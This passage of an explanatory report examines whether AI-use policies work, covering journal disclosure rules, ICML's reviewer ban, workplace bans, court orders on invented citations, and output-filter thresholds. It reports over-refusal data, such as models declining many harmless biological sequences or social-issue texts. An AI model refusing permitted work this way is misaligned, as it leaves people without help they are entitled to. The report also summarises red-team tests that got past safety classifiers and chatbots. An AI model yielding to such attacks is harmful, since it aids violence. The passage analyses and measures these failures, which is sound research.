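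The comparison cannot establish that the policies failed, although the study's title suggests they did. He and Bu did not know when each journal had adopted its policy, so a journal that introduced one in late 2024 would count as having a policy throughout, even though most of its papers came earlier. Between January and October 2025, nearly 800 more journals began to require disclosure. Journals with the most AI-written submissions may also have been the quickest to adopt a rule, which could hide a real reduction. Authors often write a paper before they choose a journal, or send it to a second journal after the first rejects it, so one journal's policy can affect papers that appear in another.

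The statistical test is also weaker than 5.2 million papers might suggest, because it compares monthly growth rates and so has only a few dozen values for each group of journals. Average growth was lower in journals with policies (0.042 against 0.059 on a logarithmic scale), but a difference of this size could easily arise by chance. The study therefore found no evidence that the policies slowed AI use, but it did not show that they had no effect.

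Few of these policies were meant to slow the growth of AI use. Nearly all the journals that require disclosure also allow AI for writing and editing, so AI use could grow as fast as before even if every author obeyed a disclosure rule. He and Bu acknowledge that reducing use may not be the policies' purpose, and that their method can't separate permitted polishing from text an AI wrote from scratch.

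Disclosure is a fairer test of a disclosure rule, and the journals do worse on it. He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76 of them, or 0.1%, disclosed using AI for writing. The rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025, but by then the estimated share of AI content was about 40 times higher than the disclosure rate. They suggest that the policies may be encouraging some authors to disclose, but *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) points out that their analysis doesn't establish this. About two thirds of the disclosures appeared in journals with policies, which is close to those journals' share of the total. This comparison is rough without knowing how many of the searched papers came from each group, but it gives no sign that a policy made disclosure more likely.

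The 0.1% probably understates how many authors disclosed using AI. He and Bu looked for statements in the methods and acknowledgements, but some journals collect them in a cover letter or an online form. In medical education, *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* reports statements in 51 of 2,046 empirical articles (2.5%). In April 2024, the BMJ Group began requiring authors to disclose and describe their AI use when they submitted a paper. AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, in *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, found that authors disclosed AI use in 1,431 of the next 25,114 submissions (5.7%).

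These studies cover different fields and periods, and the BMJ figure includes uses other than writing, so they do not prove that asking at submission works better than publishing a rule. That explanation is plausible, though, because an author who has to answer a question can't overlook the policy. Even when asked, many authors probably didn't disclose their AI use. AlFayyad and colleagues cite surveys in which 50% to 76% of researchers used AI in their work, although not necessarily in every paper. At the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR), which also makes disclosure mandatory, fewer than a quarter of authors disclosed their use of AI, according to a *Nature* story relayed in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025).

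He and Bu think some authors don't disclose AI use because they don't know the rules, while others, whom they describe as cautious, fear that editors and reviewers will think less of them. Glynn disagrees and calls failing to disclose "a lie". Each explanation needs a different remedy. A clear question on the submission form would help authors who don't know the rules. Those who fear a worse reception need assurance that an honest answer won't count against the paper, and those who are lying will probably stop only if the journal can find out.

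### What assignment, detection and penalties contribute

The best evidence comes from ICML, where chance alone decided which reviewers were under the ban on LLM use. Telling reviewers they were under the ban raised the share of reviews that looked human-written by about 13 percentage points. Many reviewers also seem to follow a rule because it is the rule. Of the 609 survey respondents who explained why they had not used an LLM, 61.7% mentioned complying with the policy.

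Letting people choose their policy may also help. Among reviewers under the ban, the detector classified 59.0% of reviews as human-written when the reviewer had preferred the ban, compared with 47.4% when the reviewer had accepted either policy. But people who ask for a ban on LLMs are probably less inclined to use them anyway, so offering the choice may have had no effect.

A ban's effect may also fade. Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, counted reviews with AI-generated text at ten AACR journals. When the journals banned generative AI from peer review in late 2023, detections fell from 46 to 34 in a quarter, then began to rise again. That is a fall of about 26%, though the abstract reports more than 50%. With numbers this small and no comparison group, even the initial fall could be due to chance.

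Markers in the submissions gave ICML the evidence to punish reviewers without relying on a general AI-text detector. It is unknown whether the markers also deterred anyone, because every submission under the conservative policy carried them, so there was no unmarked group for comparison. They flagged 1.5% of reviews under the conservative policy and 2.9% under the permissive one, where ICML took no action. The lower rate could reflect the ban on LLMs, fear of getting caught, or the kind of reviewer who agreed to work without an LLM. Markers of this type will probably catch fewer people in future. Several survey respondents called them "already obsolete" because reviewers and newer models could avoid them.

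The effect of the penalty is even harder to isolate. ICML had warned that reviewers who failed in their duties might have all their papers rejected, so the threat was part of the rule for everyone with a submission. The 497 rejections came after the reviews were in, so they could only affect how people behave at later conferences. ICML caught 398 reviewers who had a paper at risk of rejection and 108 who did not, but without the total number in each group, we can't tell from these counts which group was more careful.

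A penalty also doesn't reduce reviewers' workload, which they often gave as a reason for breaking the rules. Survey respondents suggested assigning fewer papers to each reviewer or providing an approved LLM limited to permitted tasks. NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, is testing a version of the second idea in 2026. It randomly assigns volunteers to review without assistance, with an LLM they can use freely, or with one that offers structured help. Providing an LLM would let a conference see how reviewers use it, but wouldn't stop them from using others.

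## Getting a policy followed at work, in court and under providers' terms

ICML reminded its reviewers of their policy on every paper, but more than a fifth of the survey respondents who were banned from using an LLM had still used one. Few employers, courts or AI providers have that much contact with the people their rules cover. A published rule can change what people do only if they know about it and understand what it covers. They also need a permitted way to get the work done and a reason to follow the rule, either because someone might discover a breach or because they accept the rule.

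### What employees know, and which tools they have

The largest survey on these points is *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, a consulting firm that advises companies on AI. It covered more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page. Of the employees surveyed, 34% said their employer had a policy or guidance on using generative AI, 6% said their employer banned it, 41% reported no policy, and 19% did not know whether there was one. Among employees who used AI, 56% had at some point used it at work without knowing whether it was allowed.

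Several smaller surveys come from companies that sell software or training to employers. *White-collar workers are quietly rebelling against AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports one by WalkMe, which is owned by the software company SAP. IT Brew's *Employees know about company AI policies, but break them anyway* covers one by Neon Cyber, which sells browser security, and HR Dive covers one by Anagram, which sells security training.

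| Survey | Who answered | Knowledge of the rules | Admitted behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | More than 32,000 employees in 47 countries | 19% did not know whether a policy existed | 48% of AI users had put company information into a public AI tool |
| WalkMe | 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries | 34% of workers did not know which tools their employer had approved | Not reported |
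| Anagram | 500 full-time US employees | Not reported | 45% had used banned AI tools at work |
| Neon Cyber | 227 US knowledge workers who use AI | 63% said their company had a clear policy that they understood | 48.3% had knowingly broken a company AI policy |

Neon Cyber and Anagram have an interest in reporting high breach rates, because they sell the remedy. Still, if nearly half of Neon Cyber's respondents knowingly broke a policy, ignorance of the rules can't explain every breach.

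People who know a policy may still misjudge what it covers. IT Brew's *More than one-third of IT pros aren't confident employees know AI policies* describes a survey of 241 IT professionals, 35% of whom had little or no confidence that colleagues who used AI knew the rules. Duncan Greatwood, who runs the security company Xage, told IT Brew that using AI safely depends on fine distinctions that people forget when in a hurry. He recommends repeating the policy regularly but had no data on whether this works.

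Many employees also lack an official tool that does what they need. In the Melbourne survey, 70% of employees using AI at work used free public tools, and 42% used tools their employer provided. WalkMe found that 88% of executives thought their staff had adequate tools, but only 21% of workers agreed.

Bans can be particularly hard on people who rely on AI to work around an inaccessible workplace. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, some of whom admitted secretly using AI at companies that prohibited it. One described how hard it was to find a colleague's chat message during a meeting while everyone waited. Another, who sometimes had other employees reporting to them, had chosen not to enforce a ban and "turned a blind eye" when people seemed to be using AI responsibly.

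Workers may also think punishment is unlikely. In WalkMe's survey, 78% of executives wanted to discipline people for using unapproved AI, but only 21% of workers said anyone had ever warned them about AI policy.

### Why high breach rates don't prove that bans fail

In the Melbourne survey, employees whose organisation banned generative AI were the most likely to admit behaviour such as uploading company information to public tools. The share who did was 67% under a ban, 56% under a policy that guided use, 38% among people unsure whether a policy existed and 33% where there was none. According to the survey report, this suggests that outright bans may be ineffective.

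However, these percentages cover only employees who use AI, and a ban may reduce their number. Suppose that 60 of a firm's 100 employees use AI before a ban, and 20 of them upload confidential files. After the ban, 45 stop using AI, and 10 of the remaining 15 upload files. The number of people uploading files has halved, but the breach rate among users has doubled from 33% to 67% because the survey no longer counts the most obedient employees.

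Some uploads may also have come before the ban, because employees reported how often they had done these things but not when. Employers with the most confidential data, or the most trouble with AI, may be the most likely to impose a ban. The "almost half" figure includes people who answered "rarely". About a third of AI users said they uploaded company information at least sometimes.

Some employees do follow workplace restrictions on AI. In the Melbourne survey, 27% of employees never used AI at work, and 14% of this group (about 4% of all employees) said one reason was that AI tools were not approved or allowed. A Danish survey by Humlum and Vestergaard, summarised in *AI and jobs* (2025), also found that many non-users named their employer's restrictions as a barrier. These answers show that rules stop some use, but not whether the employees made better decisions without AI.

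There is little academic evidence on the content of policies. *Chat First, Worry Later* (2026) asked employees how they used ChatGPT at work and compared the types of policy their employers had. People with a policy knew somewhat more about how ChatGPT processes their data, but the type of policy made little difference to how they used it. The researchers drew no firm conclusion from this and called for more detailed work on how different policies affect use.

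Usage logs don't rely on people to report their own behavior accurately. *When Less Is More* (2026) used them to study a rule that required AI use rather than restricting it. A firm opened an AI assistant to all staff on March 1, 2025, and by the end of the month only 14.8% had tried it. On March 31 it introduced a 200-query requirement, and the number of first-time users rose sharply. The rule applied to every branch, so there was no comparison group, but the timing makes the rule the likely cause of the increase.

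That employer supplied the tool and could count the queries. An employer that forbids staff to paste client data into their personal accounts usually can't count breaches, and staff can easily get around the rule. People can also submit a query without using the answer in a decision, so even this firm's logs could not show whether the policy affected decisions.

### Court rules on AI-assisted filings

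Courts can detect invented citations unusually well, because anyone with access to legal records can check whether a cited case exists. In 2023 P. Kevin Castel, a federal judge in Manhattan, penalised two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had invented (Hicks, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026). In May of that year, Judge Brantley Starr in Texas issued the first standing order on AI, which covered the cases before him. Hundreds of American judges have since issued orders, rules or guidance, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025).

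Some of these only repeat existing duties. Others require more:

- **Verification.** Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules to cover whether cited authorities "exist and are accurately cited", as the National Law Review reports. The amendment applies to people who represent themselves as well as to lawyers. Texas has proposed a similar representation by everyone who signs a filing, and the State Bar of California has proposed a duty for lawyers to verify citations, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026).
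- **Disclosure and certification.** Judge Kai Scott in Pennsylvania requires filers to disclose generative AI and certify that their citations are accurate, as Crowell & Moring's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist* describes. A New York court listed in Ropes & Gray's *New York* guide told parties that it would strike AI-assisted filings that lacked a signed certificate.
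- **Prohibition.** Judge Sharon Coleman in Illinois forbids the use of AI to "draft memoranda".

In *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (National Law Review, 2026), Ryan Walter argues that certification adds almost nothing for lawyers. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure already makes them certify that their legal claims have a basis in existing law, and a lawyer who ignores that duty has no obvious reason to take a second certification seriously. Walter also points out that a lawyer could research with AI, write the memorandum unaided and still cite a case that does not exist, all without breaking Coleman's ban.

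His argument is weaker for people without lawyers, who may never have heard of Rule 11. They account for much of the problem. eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026) sorted a public list of 982 cases in March 2026. Of these, 412 involved only Americans representing themselves and 257 involved only American lawyers. Self-represented people could learn something new from a certificate if the court shows it to them when they file. Few of them will probably see a standing order on a judge's web page.

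People have almost completely ignored a disclosure rule at Canada's Federal Court. Since December 2023, the court has required a signed declaration with any filing that contains AI-generated content. In May 2024, it promised not to hold a declaration against anyone. Such a promise might help journal authors who fear a worse reception if they disclose AI use, but by November 2024 the court had received only two declarations, in a year when it expected 24,000 cases, according to Schmitz (2024), in *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar's & litigants' non-disclosure*.

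The judges then published videos explaining the rule. Almost a year later, Chief Justice Paul Crampton said that very few lawyers had declared AI use, although more than half the audience at conferences raised their hands when asked if they used it. Schmitz (2025), in *CJ Crampton says Federal Court 'won't hesitate' to impose costs on lawyers*, reports that the first lawyer the court ordered to pay personally for not disclosing AI use had to pay $100. The court discovered his AI use only because two of his citations were fake, so a lawyer who used AI and checked the citations ran little risk by not disclosing it.

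### The count of invented citations

The most widely cited record is a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, of court decisions in cases where somebody filed invented citations or other false material from AI. It held 2,334 cases on November 23, 2026, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. The quarterly number fell during the year from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. *Commit or Abstain?*, written in October, describes the cases as still growing in number, which is consistent with a rising total even as the quarterly figures fall.

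Part of the fall may disappear as Charlotin finds more cases. By the quarterly figures, about 940 cases date from before 2026. The list held only 982 in early March, two months into the busiest quarter, so he probably added a few hundred cases from that period later. The most recent quarters may be incomplete in the same way.

Charlotin credits the decline largely to better models and tools, and has concluded that hallucinations are not a major problem. Earlier test results were less encouraging. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) examined more than 8,000 citations in legal documents written by successive OpenAI models. GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of its citations, a higher rate than a GPT-4o release from August 2024, and newer models also cited more cases per document. But GPT-5.1 came out in late 2025, so these results are weak evidence about the models lawyers were using by autumn 2026.

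Nobody has published data comparing courts that have AI rules with courts that don't. Oliver Roberts, a law professor, complains in Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* (2026) that without central records, nobody can tell whether standing orders deter invented citations. Walter concludes from more than 1,500 American cases that disclosure requirements "are not working". That number can't support his conclusion, because it includes cases from courts without such requirements and doesn't show how many fake citations there would have been if no court had required disclosure. A simple comparison of courts could also mislead, since judges may adopt a rule after a bad experience and then look harder for fakes.

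Researchers could do a better study because many federal courts assign cases to judges largely at random, and judges in the same courthouse often have different AI rules. They could run every filing through the same citation checker and compare how often fake citations appear before judges with and without a rule. This would also catch fake citations that no judge or opponent had noticed.

A lawyer who knows that AI can invent quotations may still fail to check its output. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer in Louisiana whose clerk found invented quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven more quotations that were invented or misrepresented, fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

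Walter proposes that filers attach a copy of every case they cite, so that the court's software could reject any citation without a matching document. The copy would replace a promise to check the citations, and a filer can't produce one for an invented case. This requirement would not have stopped false quotations attributed to real decisions, unless the software also compared the quotations with the text. It would also create extra work for honest filers, including people without a lawyer.

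### Providers' terms and the October 2025 confusion

AI providers know less about compliance than a court does, because the human review that OpenAI and Anthropic require for some high-stakes uses takes place in the customer's office. The requirement can still protect the provider, for example as a defence in a lawsuit, even if few customers follow it.

Users can also mistake a change in the terms for a change in the product. On October 29, 2025, OpenAI published a single set of usage policies for all its services. It prohibited tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Posts on social media and some news reports said that ChatGPT would no longer give medical or legal advice. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on health, replied on X that this was not true, the restriction was not new and the model's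 behaviour had not changed. An earlier version of the policies already set a similar limit for developers building on OpenAI's models.

The text did appear to forbid something that ChatGPT went on doing every day, at least if "advice" includes answers to a patient's own questions. OpenAI evidently meant to restrict people who use its models to supply professional advice, and to leave individuals free to ask about their health, but the wording did not make this clear. Nobody appears to have measured whether the reports led anyone to stop asking ChatGPT about symptoms, or to see a doctor instead. If they did, a misreading of the policy changed people's decisions without any change in ChatGPT's output.

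### Whether people can do the review that the rules require

A requirement for human review assumes that the reviewer can tell a good recommendation from a bad one. Ben Green challenged this assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 policies. Some prohibited fully automated decisions, some required that officials be free to overrule the algorithm, and some required "meaningful" oversight, for instance by giving officials an explanation of the algorithm's output.

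Green reviews evidence that people oversee algorithms badly. They tend to defer to wrong recommendations, and when they do overrule an algorithm, they often make the decision worse. Explanations don't reliably help, and can make people more willing to accept an error. He then argues that an oversight rule can do harm if the oversight doesn't work, because an agency can justify adopting a faulty tool by saying that a person has the last word, then blame that person when the tool fails. Green would require agencies to show in advance that the algorithm is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works, and then submit this evidence for public approval.

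He wrote about governments, but his first point applies equally to a company that uses a chatbot under a provider's terms. Anthropic's requirement that reviewers have authority to change the recommendation gives them the power to object, but it does not give them time, or a way to notice that a fluent summary has left something out. In the puzzle experiments by Shaw and Nave, people were free to reject the AI's answers but still accepted most of the wrong ones. In the Melbourne survey, two thirds of employees who used AI said they had at some point relied on its output without evaluating it.

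The best reply to Green is that some reviewers do catch errors, and their working conditions help explain why. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied staff who screened calls to a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania. A technical fault had made the screening tool show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault. They could check the score against the details of the call and the family's records.

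Charlotin's database supports the same reply. It contains only cases where somebody noticed what the AI had made up, often the opposing lawyer or the judge. Both could look up the citation, and the opposing lawyer also stood to gain from finding a fake. The lawyer who filed the document could have looked it up too, but was often short of time and trusted the tool.

This reply limits Green's argument more than it refutes it, because he asks for evidence that oversight works rather than claiming it never can. It also implies that an employer should give a reviewer information the AI did not supply, time to use it and some reason to look for mistakes. A manager who approves a dismissal from an AI's summary may have none of these. The employee has a reason to look, and may know that the late task fell during sick leave. Telling people that AI produced a recommendation about them, as Anthropic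 requires, could therefore help catch errors the reviewer misses, if they hear about it early enough to object and someone has to answer them.

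## Setting an output filter: thresholds, errors and missing context

Unlike the hotline staff in Pennsylvania, an output filter usually works only from the text of the conversation. Whoever sets its threshold decides how many harmful conversations to let through in order to block fewer harmless ones.

### From a score to an action

A filter works in four steps.

1. The filter's maker defines what it should look for. The definition can be a list of categories, such as violence and self-harm, or a longer document. Anthropic writes a "constitution" of allowed and forbidden content, generates artificial examples from it, and trains Claude's filters on them, according to *Exstill* (2026).
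2. A classifier, which is a model trained to sort text, reads the request, the answer or the whole conversation and gives it a score. A higher score means that the text looks more like the forbidden examples.
3. The software compares the score with a threshold. OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a filter that outside developers can use too, returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each category, as Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, describe.
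4. If the score passes the threshold, the software acts. It can block the text, rewrite it, show it with a warning, or refer the conversation to a person.

Each action can have its own threshold. A provider might add a warning at a score of 0.5, ask a person to review the case at 0.8 and block at 0.95. Telling the police usually requires much stronger evidence than closing an account. Before the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, OpenAI had banned the shooter but had not alerted the police. It said her policy violations did not show "credible and imminent planning", according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. Despite the ban, she regained access to ChatGPT before the attack.

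What the classifier reads also matters. A classifier that reads only the request can act before the model writes anything, but it can't take the answer into account. If it reads only the answer, it can miss a meaning that depends on the question. For example, "Yes, twice that amount" could be about flour or a drug. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic replaced separate classifiers for requests and answers with one that checks the answer against the request while the model is still writing. Testers trying to defeat the old system found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts, compared with two in 226,000 for the new one. The rate fell by about half, although two cases are too few for a precise comparison. The new system also cost about 50% more to run.

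To reduce the cost, developers put a cheap classifier in front of an expensive one. In one version that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the first classifier screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to the second. *Exstill* describes a similar arrangement at Google DeepMind, where a small classifier passes about 8% of traffic to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination is more accurate than Flash alone and costs about a fiftieth as much. Because a flag from the first classifier leads only to a second check, developers can set its flagging threshold low. But any harmful conversation it misses never reaches the better classifier.

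### Three measures of error

Three numbers describe how well a filter separates harmful from harmless conversations:

- The detection rate is the share of harmful conversations that the filter flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are in fact harmful.

A filter's precision, the share of its blocks that are correct, depends partly on how common the harm is. In an invented example, a filter screens 1,000,000 conversations, of which 5,000 are harmful. It blocks 90% of the harmful ones and 1% of the rest. It therefore blocks 4,500 harmful conversations, misses 500, and wrongly blocks 9,950 of the 995,000 harmless ones. Only 31% of its 14,450 blocks are correct, even though both of its error rates sound low.

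A stricter setting uses a lower threshold than a looser one, so the filter blocks on less evidence. The table's error rates for the two settings are also invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Setting | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Harmful conversations stopped | Harmless conversations stopped | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 70% | 0.1% | 3,500 | 995 | 78% |
| Original | 90% | 1% | 4,500 | 9,950 | 31% |
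| Stricter | 98% | 5% | 4,900 | 49,750 | 9% |

Moving from the looser setting to the original one stops 1,000 more harmful conversations and 8,955 more harmless ones, or about nine harmless conversations for each harmful one. Moving from there to the stricter setting stops only 400 more harmful conversations but 39,800 more harmless ones, or about 100 for each harmful one.

A filter's precision is much lower when the harm it looks for is rare. With a false-positive rate of 0.05%, the original filter would block about 500 harmless conversations, and 90% of its blocks would be correct. If the same filter looked for a harm that occurred in 10 out of a million conversations, it would catch nine of them and still block about 500 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its blocks would be correct.

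### Choosing a threshold

Low precision can be acceptable if the harm is grave enough. In the example, the stricter setting is worthwhile only if the good from stopping one more harmful conversation outweighs the damage from stopping 100 harmless ones. In general, if a correct block prevents harm *H* and a wrong block does damage *D*, blocking is worthwhile when the probability that the conversation is harmful exceeds *D* / (*D* + *H*). A classifier's score may not equal that probability, so the filter's maker has to check whether, say, about 80% of the conversations that score 0.8 are harmful.

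*H* is the harm that the block prevents, which can be much less than the harm the user intends. If half of the people whom the filter correctly blocks get the same help elsewhere and go ahead, *H* is half as large. The stricter setting would then be justified only if deterring one person were worth stopping about 200 harmless conversations. A provider that ignores this displacement will therefore set its filter too strictly.

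The filter's action also changes *C*. A wrong block can leave somebody without an answer, but a wrong warning takes only a few seconds of their time. Referring conversations to a person takes staff time. At three minutes each, reading the 14,450 conversations that the original filter flagged would take more than 700 hours. A provider could block only the highest scores and use less burdensome actions for the rest.

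Developers often set a threshold by first deciding how many false alarms they can tolerate. Cunningham and colleagues set one threshold so that the filter would flag 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots, and then measured how hard the filter was to defeat. For the first classifier in their two-stage system, which uses little compute, they instead chose a threshold that caught the vast majority of known harmful examples.

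A buyer can run a filter for a few weeks without letting it block anything, then read a few hundred of the conversations it flagged to get a fair estimate of its precision. The detection rate is much harder to estimate, because nobody knows which harmful conversations the filter missed. In the example, the 500 missed conversations are among 985,550 that the filter passed, so a random sample of 2,000 would contain about one on average. Developers therefore test with requests they already know to be harmful, and the result holds only for requests like those.

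Changing the threshold fixes only some failures. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) tested a classifier that pushes a language model towards refusal whenever it labels a prompt harmful. With Google's Gemma, most of the remaining failures were harmful prompts that the classifier had labelled harmless, and a better threshold would have fixed most of these. With Alibaba's Qwen, the classifier had usually labelled the prompt harmful, but the model answered anyway.

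### The same words from a nurse and a patient at risk

Suppose someone asks how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. The question could come from a nurse checking a prescription, a parent who has found an open bottle, or a person thinking of suicide. If they use the same words and the classifier has no other context, it must give all three the same score, so any threshold will block either all of them or none.

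If 990 of every 1,000 people who asked the same question were nurses, parents and carers, and the other 10 were at risk, even a perfect classifier could only give each question a 1% chance of coming from somebody at risk. Blocking the question would stop 99 people with a good reason to ask for every one it might protect, and that person would also lose any safety advice in the answer.

Information outside the message can separate these cases. Earlier messages may mention a hospital shift or a wish to die, which is a good reason to score the whole conversation. The operator may also know who its users are. In a hospital's staff tool, almost everyone who asks about doses is a professional, so the filter would mostly block professionals and the hospital has reason to loosen it. A public app can't assume this or verify a job title that somebody types into the chat. A provider can also have the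 assistant give everyone the safe limit and the number of an emergency line.

### Published rates of detection and over-refusal

Most of the recent figures come from developers testing their own products. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless responses to 98.76% of requests that broke the company's policy, compared with 97.27% for Opus 4. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* reports 99.78% for Opus 4.5, but describes this test as saturated and over-refusal as the more informative measure. Opus 4.5 declined 0.23% of harmless requests on sensitive topics, compared with 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5.

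Newer models do not always score better. *Section 8*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the 2026 model gave harmless responses to 97.84% of forbidden requests. That was 1.4 percentage points lower than Opus 4.6's rate, which means that more than twice as many harmful answers got through.

Anthropic's latest system cards describe the trade-off between missing harmful requests and blocking harmless ones. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in its coding product much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones. For Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for its cybersecurity filters and accepted that they would block some harmless uses. It said the new filters still made fewer of these mistakes than Fable 5's filters did at launch.

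Anthropic also uses filters to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, which announced the first version, says that in automated tests the success rate of attempts to get past Claude's safeguards fell from 86% to 4.4%. *Exstill* says that refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points with the filters, which Anthropic says was not statistically significant.

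Cunningham and colleagues, all at Anthropic, ran the newer system on real traffic without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05% of conversations. That figure includes correct flags, so wrong ones can't have exceeded 0.05%. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a single method that drew fully detailed answers to all eight test questions. This shows that the system is hard to defeat, but it doesn't measure how often the system catches harmful requests in ordinary traffic.

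Outside researchers have tested narrower kinds of material:

- *BioFirewall* (2026), which proposes a way to screen biological designs, recorded how often Claude models refused to assess sequences for toxins and harmless sequences.
- Dai and colleagues asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues in 2025.
- The Oversight Board, a body best known for reviewing Meta's content decisions, asked ten models for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. In Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, the models refused 14% of requests about countries with permissive speech rules and 34% of those about restrictive ones.

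Over-refusal varies widely with the material. The table also includes results from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on Anthropic's first filters, for questions from two test sets.

| Harmless material | System | Share stopped or declined | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations with Claude | Anthropic's newer filters | At most 0.05% | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Requests on sensitive topics | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.23% | Anthropic |
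| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a general exam set | Anthropic's first filters | 1.50% | Anthropic |
| Wikipedia pages on social issues | GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek | 1.2% to 3.9% | Dai and colleagues |
| Harmless biological sequences | Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6% | *BioFirewall* |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level set | Anthropic's first filters | 26.05% | Anthropic |
| Harmless biological sequences | Claude Sonnet 5 | 37.6% | *BioFirewall* |

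The low rates at the top are compatible with the high ones at the bottom. If one conversation in 1,000 were an advanced chemistry question and a filter wrongly stopped a quarter of them, the overall false-positive rate would rise by only 0.025 percentage points. A provider could report a low average while chemists found the product of little use for their work. In the 2025 paper, larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, so the rates for the first filters may overstate the problem today.

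*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) found the same pattern when it compared two text filters on the same harmful prompts and two sets of harmless ones. With ordinary harmless prompts, the first filter's block rate was 87 percentage points higher for harmful prompts than for harmless ones, and the second filter's was 80 points higher. With harmless prompts chosen to look suspicious, the gaps were 22 and 71 points, so the first filter went from slightly better than the second to far worse. Anyone comparing products should therefore test them on the harmless requests that their own users send.

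The results in *BioFirewall* show that improving a filter's ability to tell harmful sequences from harmless ones can help more than changing its threshold. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% of the toxin sequences and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. But Sonnet 5 refused nearly six times as many harmless sequences. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused no sequences of either kind, so a test on harmless sequences alone would have given it a perfect score.

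Some of these refusals had causes other than safety. In the first round of tests by Dai and colleagues, 103 of GPT-4.1's 166 refusals gave the length of the text as the reason. Refusal rates also changed without notice. GPT-4.1 began refusing much more material about Israel in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing material about medication abortion in early September. An organisation that tests a product only once, before buying it, would miss such changes.

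A finished product's refusal rate also reflects both the model's training and any filters around it. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit Technical Brief* (2026) describes a way to estimate how much protection the finished product adds. Auditors send requests to the same model through the developers' interface, which has few added safeguards, and through the public chat window, then compare the results. The developers' version may also have filters, so the difference measures only the extra protection in the consumer product.

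Determined users sometimes get past filters. Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) reports that government investigators did so with four popular chatbots in May 2026.

### The CNN and CCDH test of ten chatbots

In March 2026, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published a test of whether chatbots would help someone who seemed to be planning an attack. Between November 5 and December 11, 2025, researchers posed as 13-year-old boys, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*. They used 18 scenarios, half set in the United States and half in Ireland, including school shootings, assassinations and bombings.

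Each conversation had four questions. The first two suggested that the user was troubled and interested in past violence, and the last two asked about a location and a weapon. In an example from Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence*, the last two questions ask for a map of a school and for somewhere to buy a gun. A parent could ask for the map and a hunter could ask about the gun, so a filter that scored each message separately would have little reason to stop either question. The test therefore partly measured whether the products took the earlier questions into account.

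The researchers ran each scenario twice and scored the last two answers each time, which gave 72 answers for each chatbot and 720 in all. They counted an answer as assistance if it gave usable information about weapons, places to buy them or targets. An answer counted as a refusal only if it said that the chatbot would not provide the information and contained nothing usable. They put irrelevant or overly vague attempts to help in a third group, as MEXC's *Popular chatbots become ‘willing accomplices’ in violent attacks* (2026) explains.

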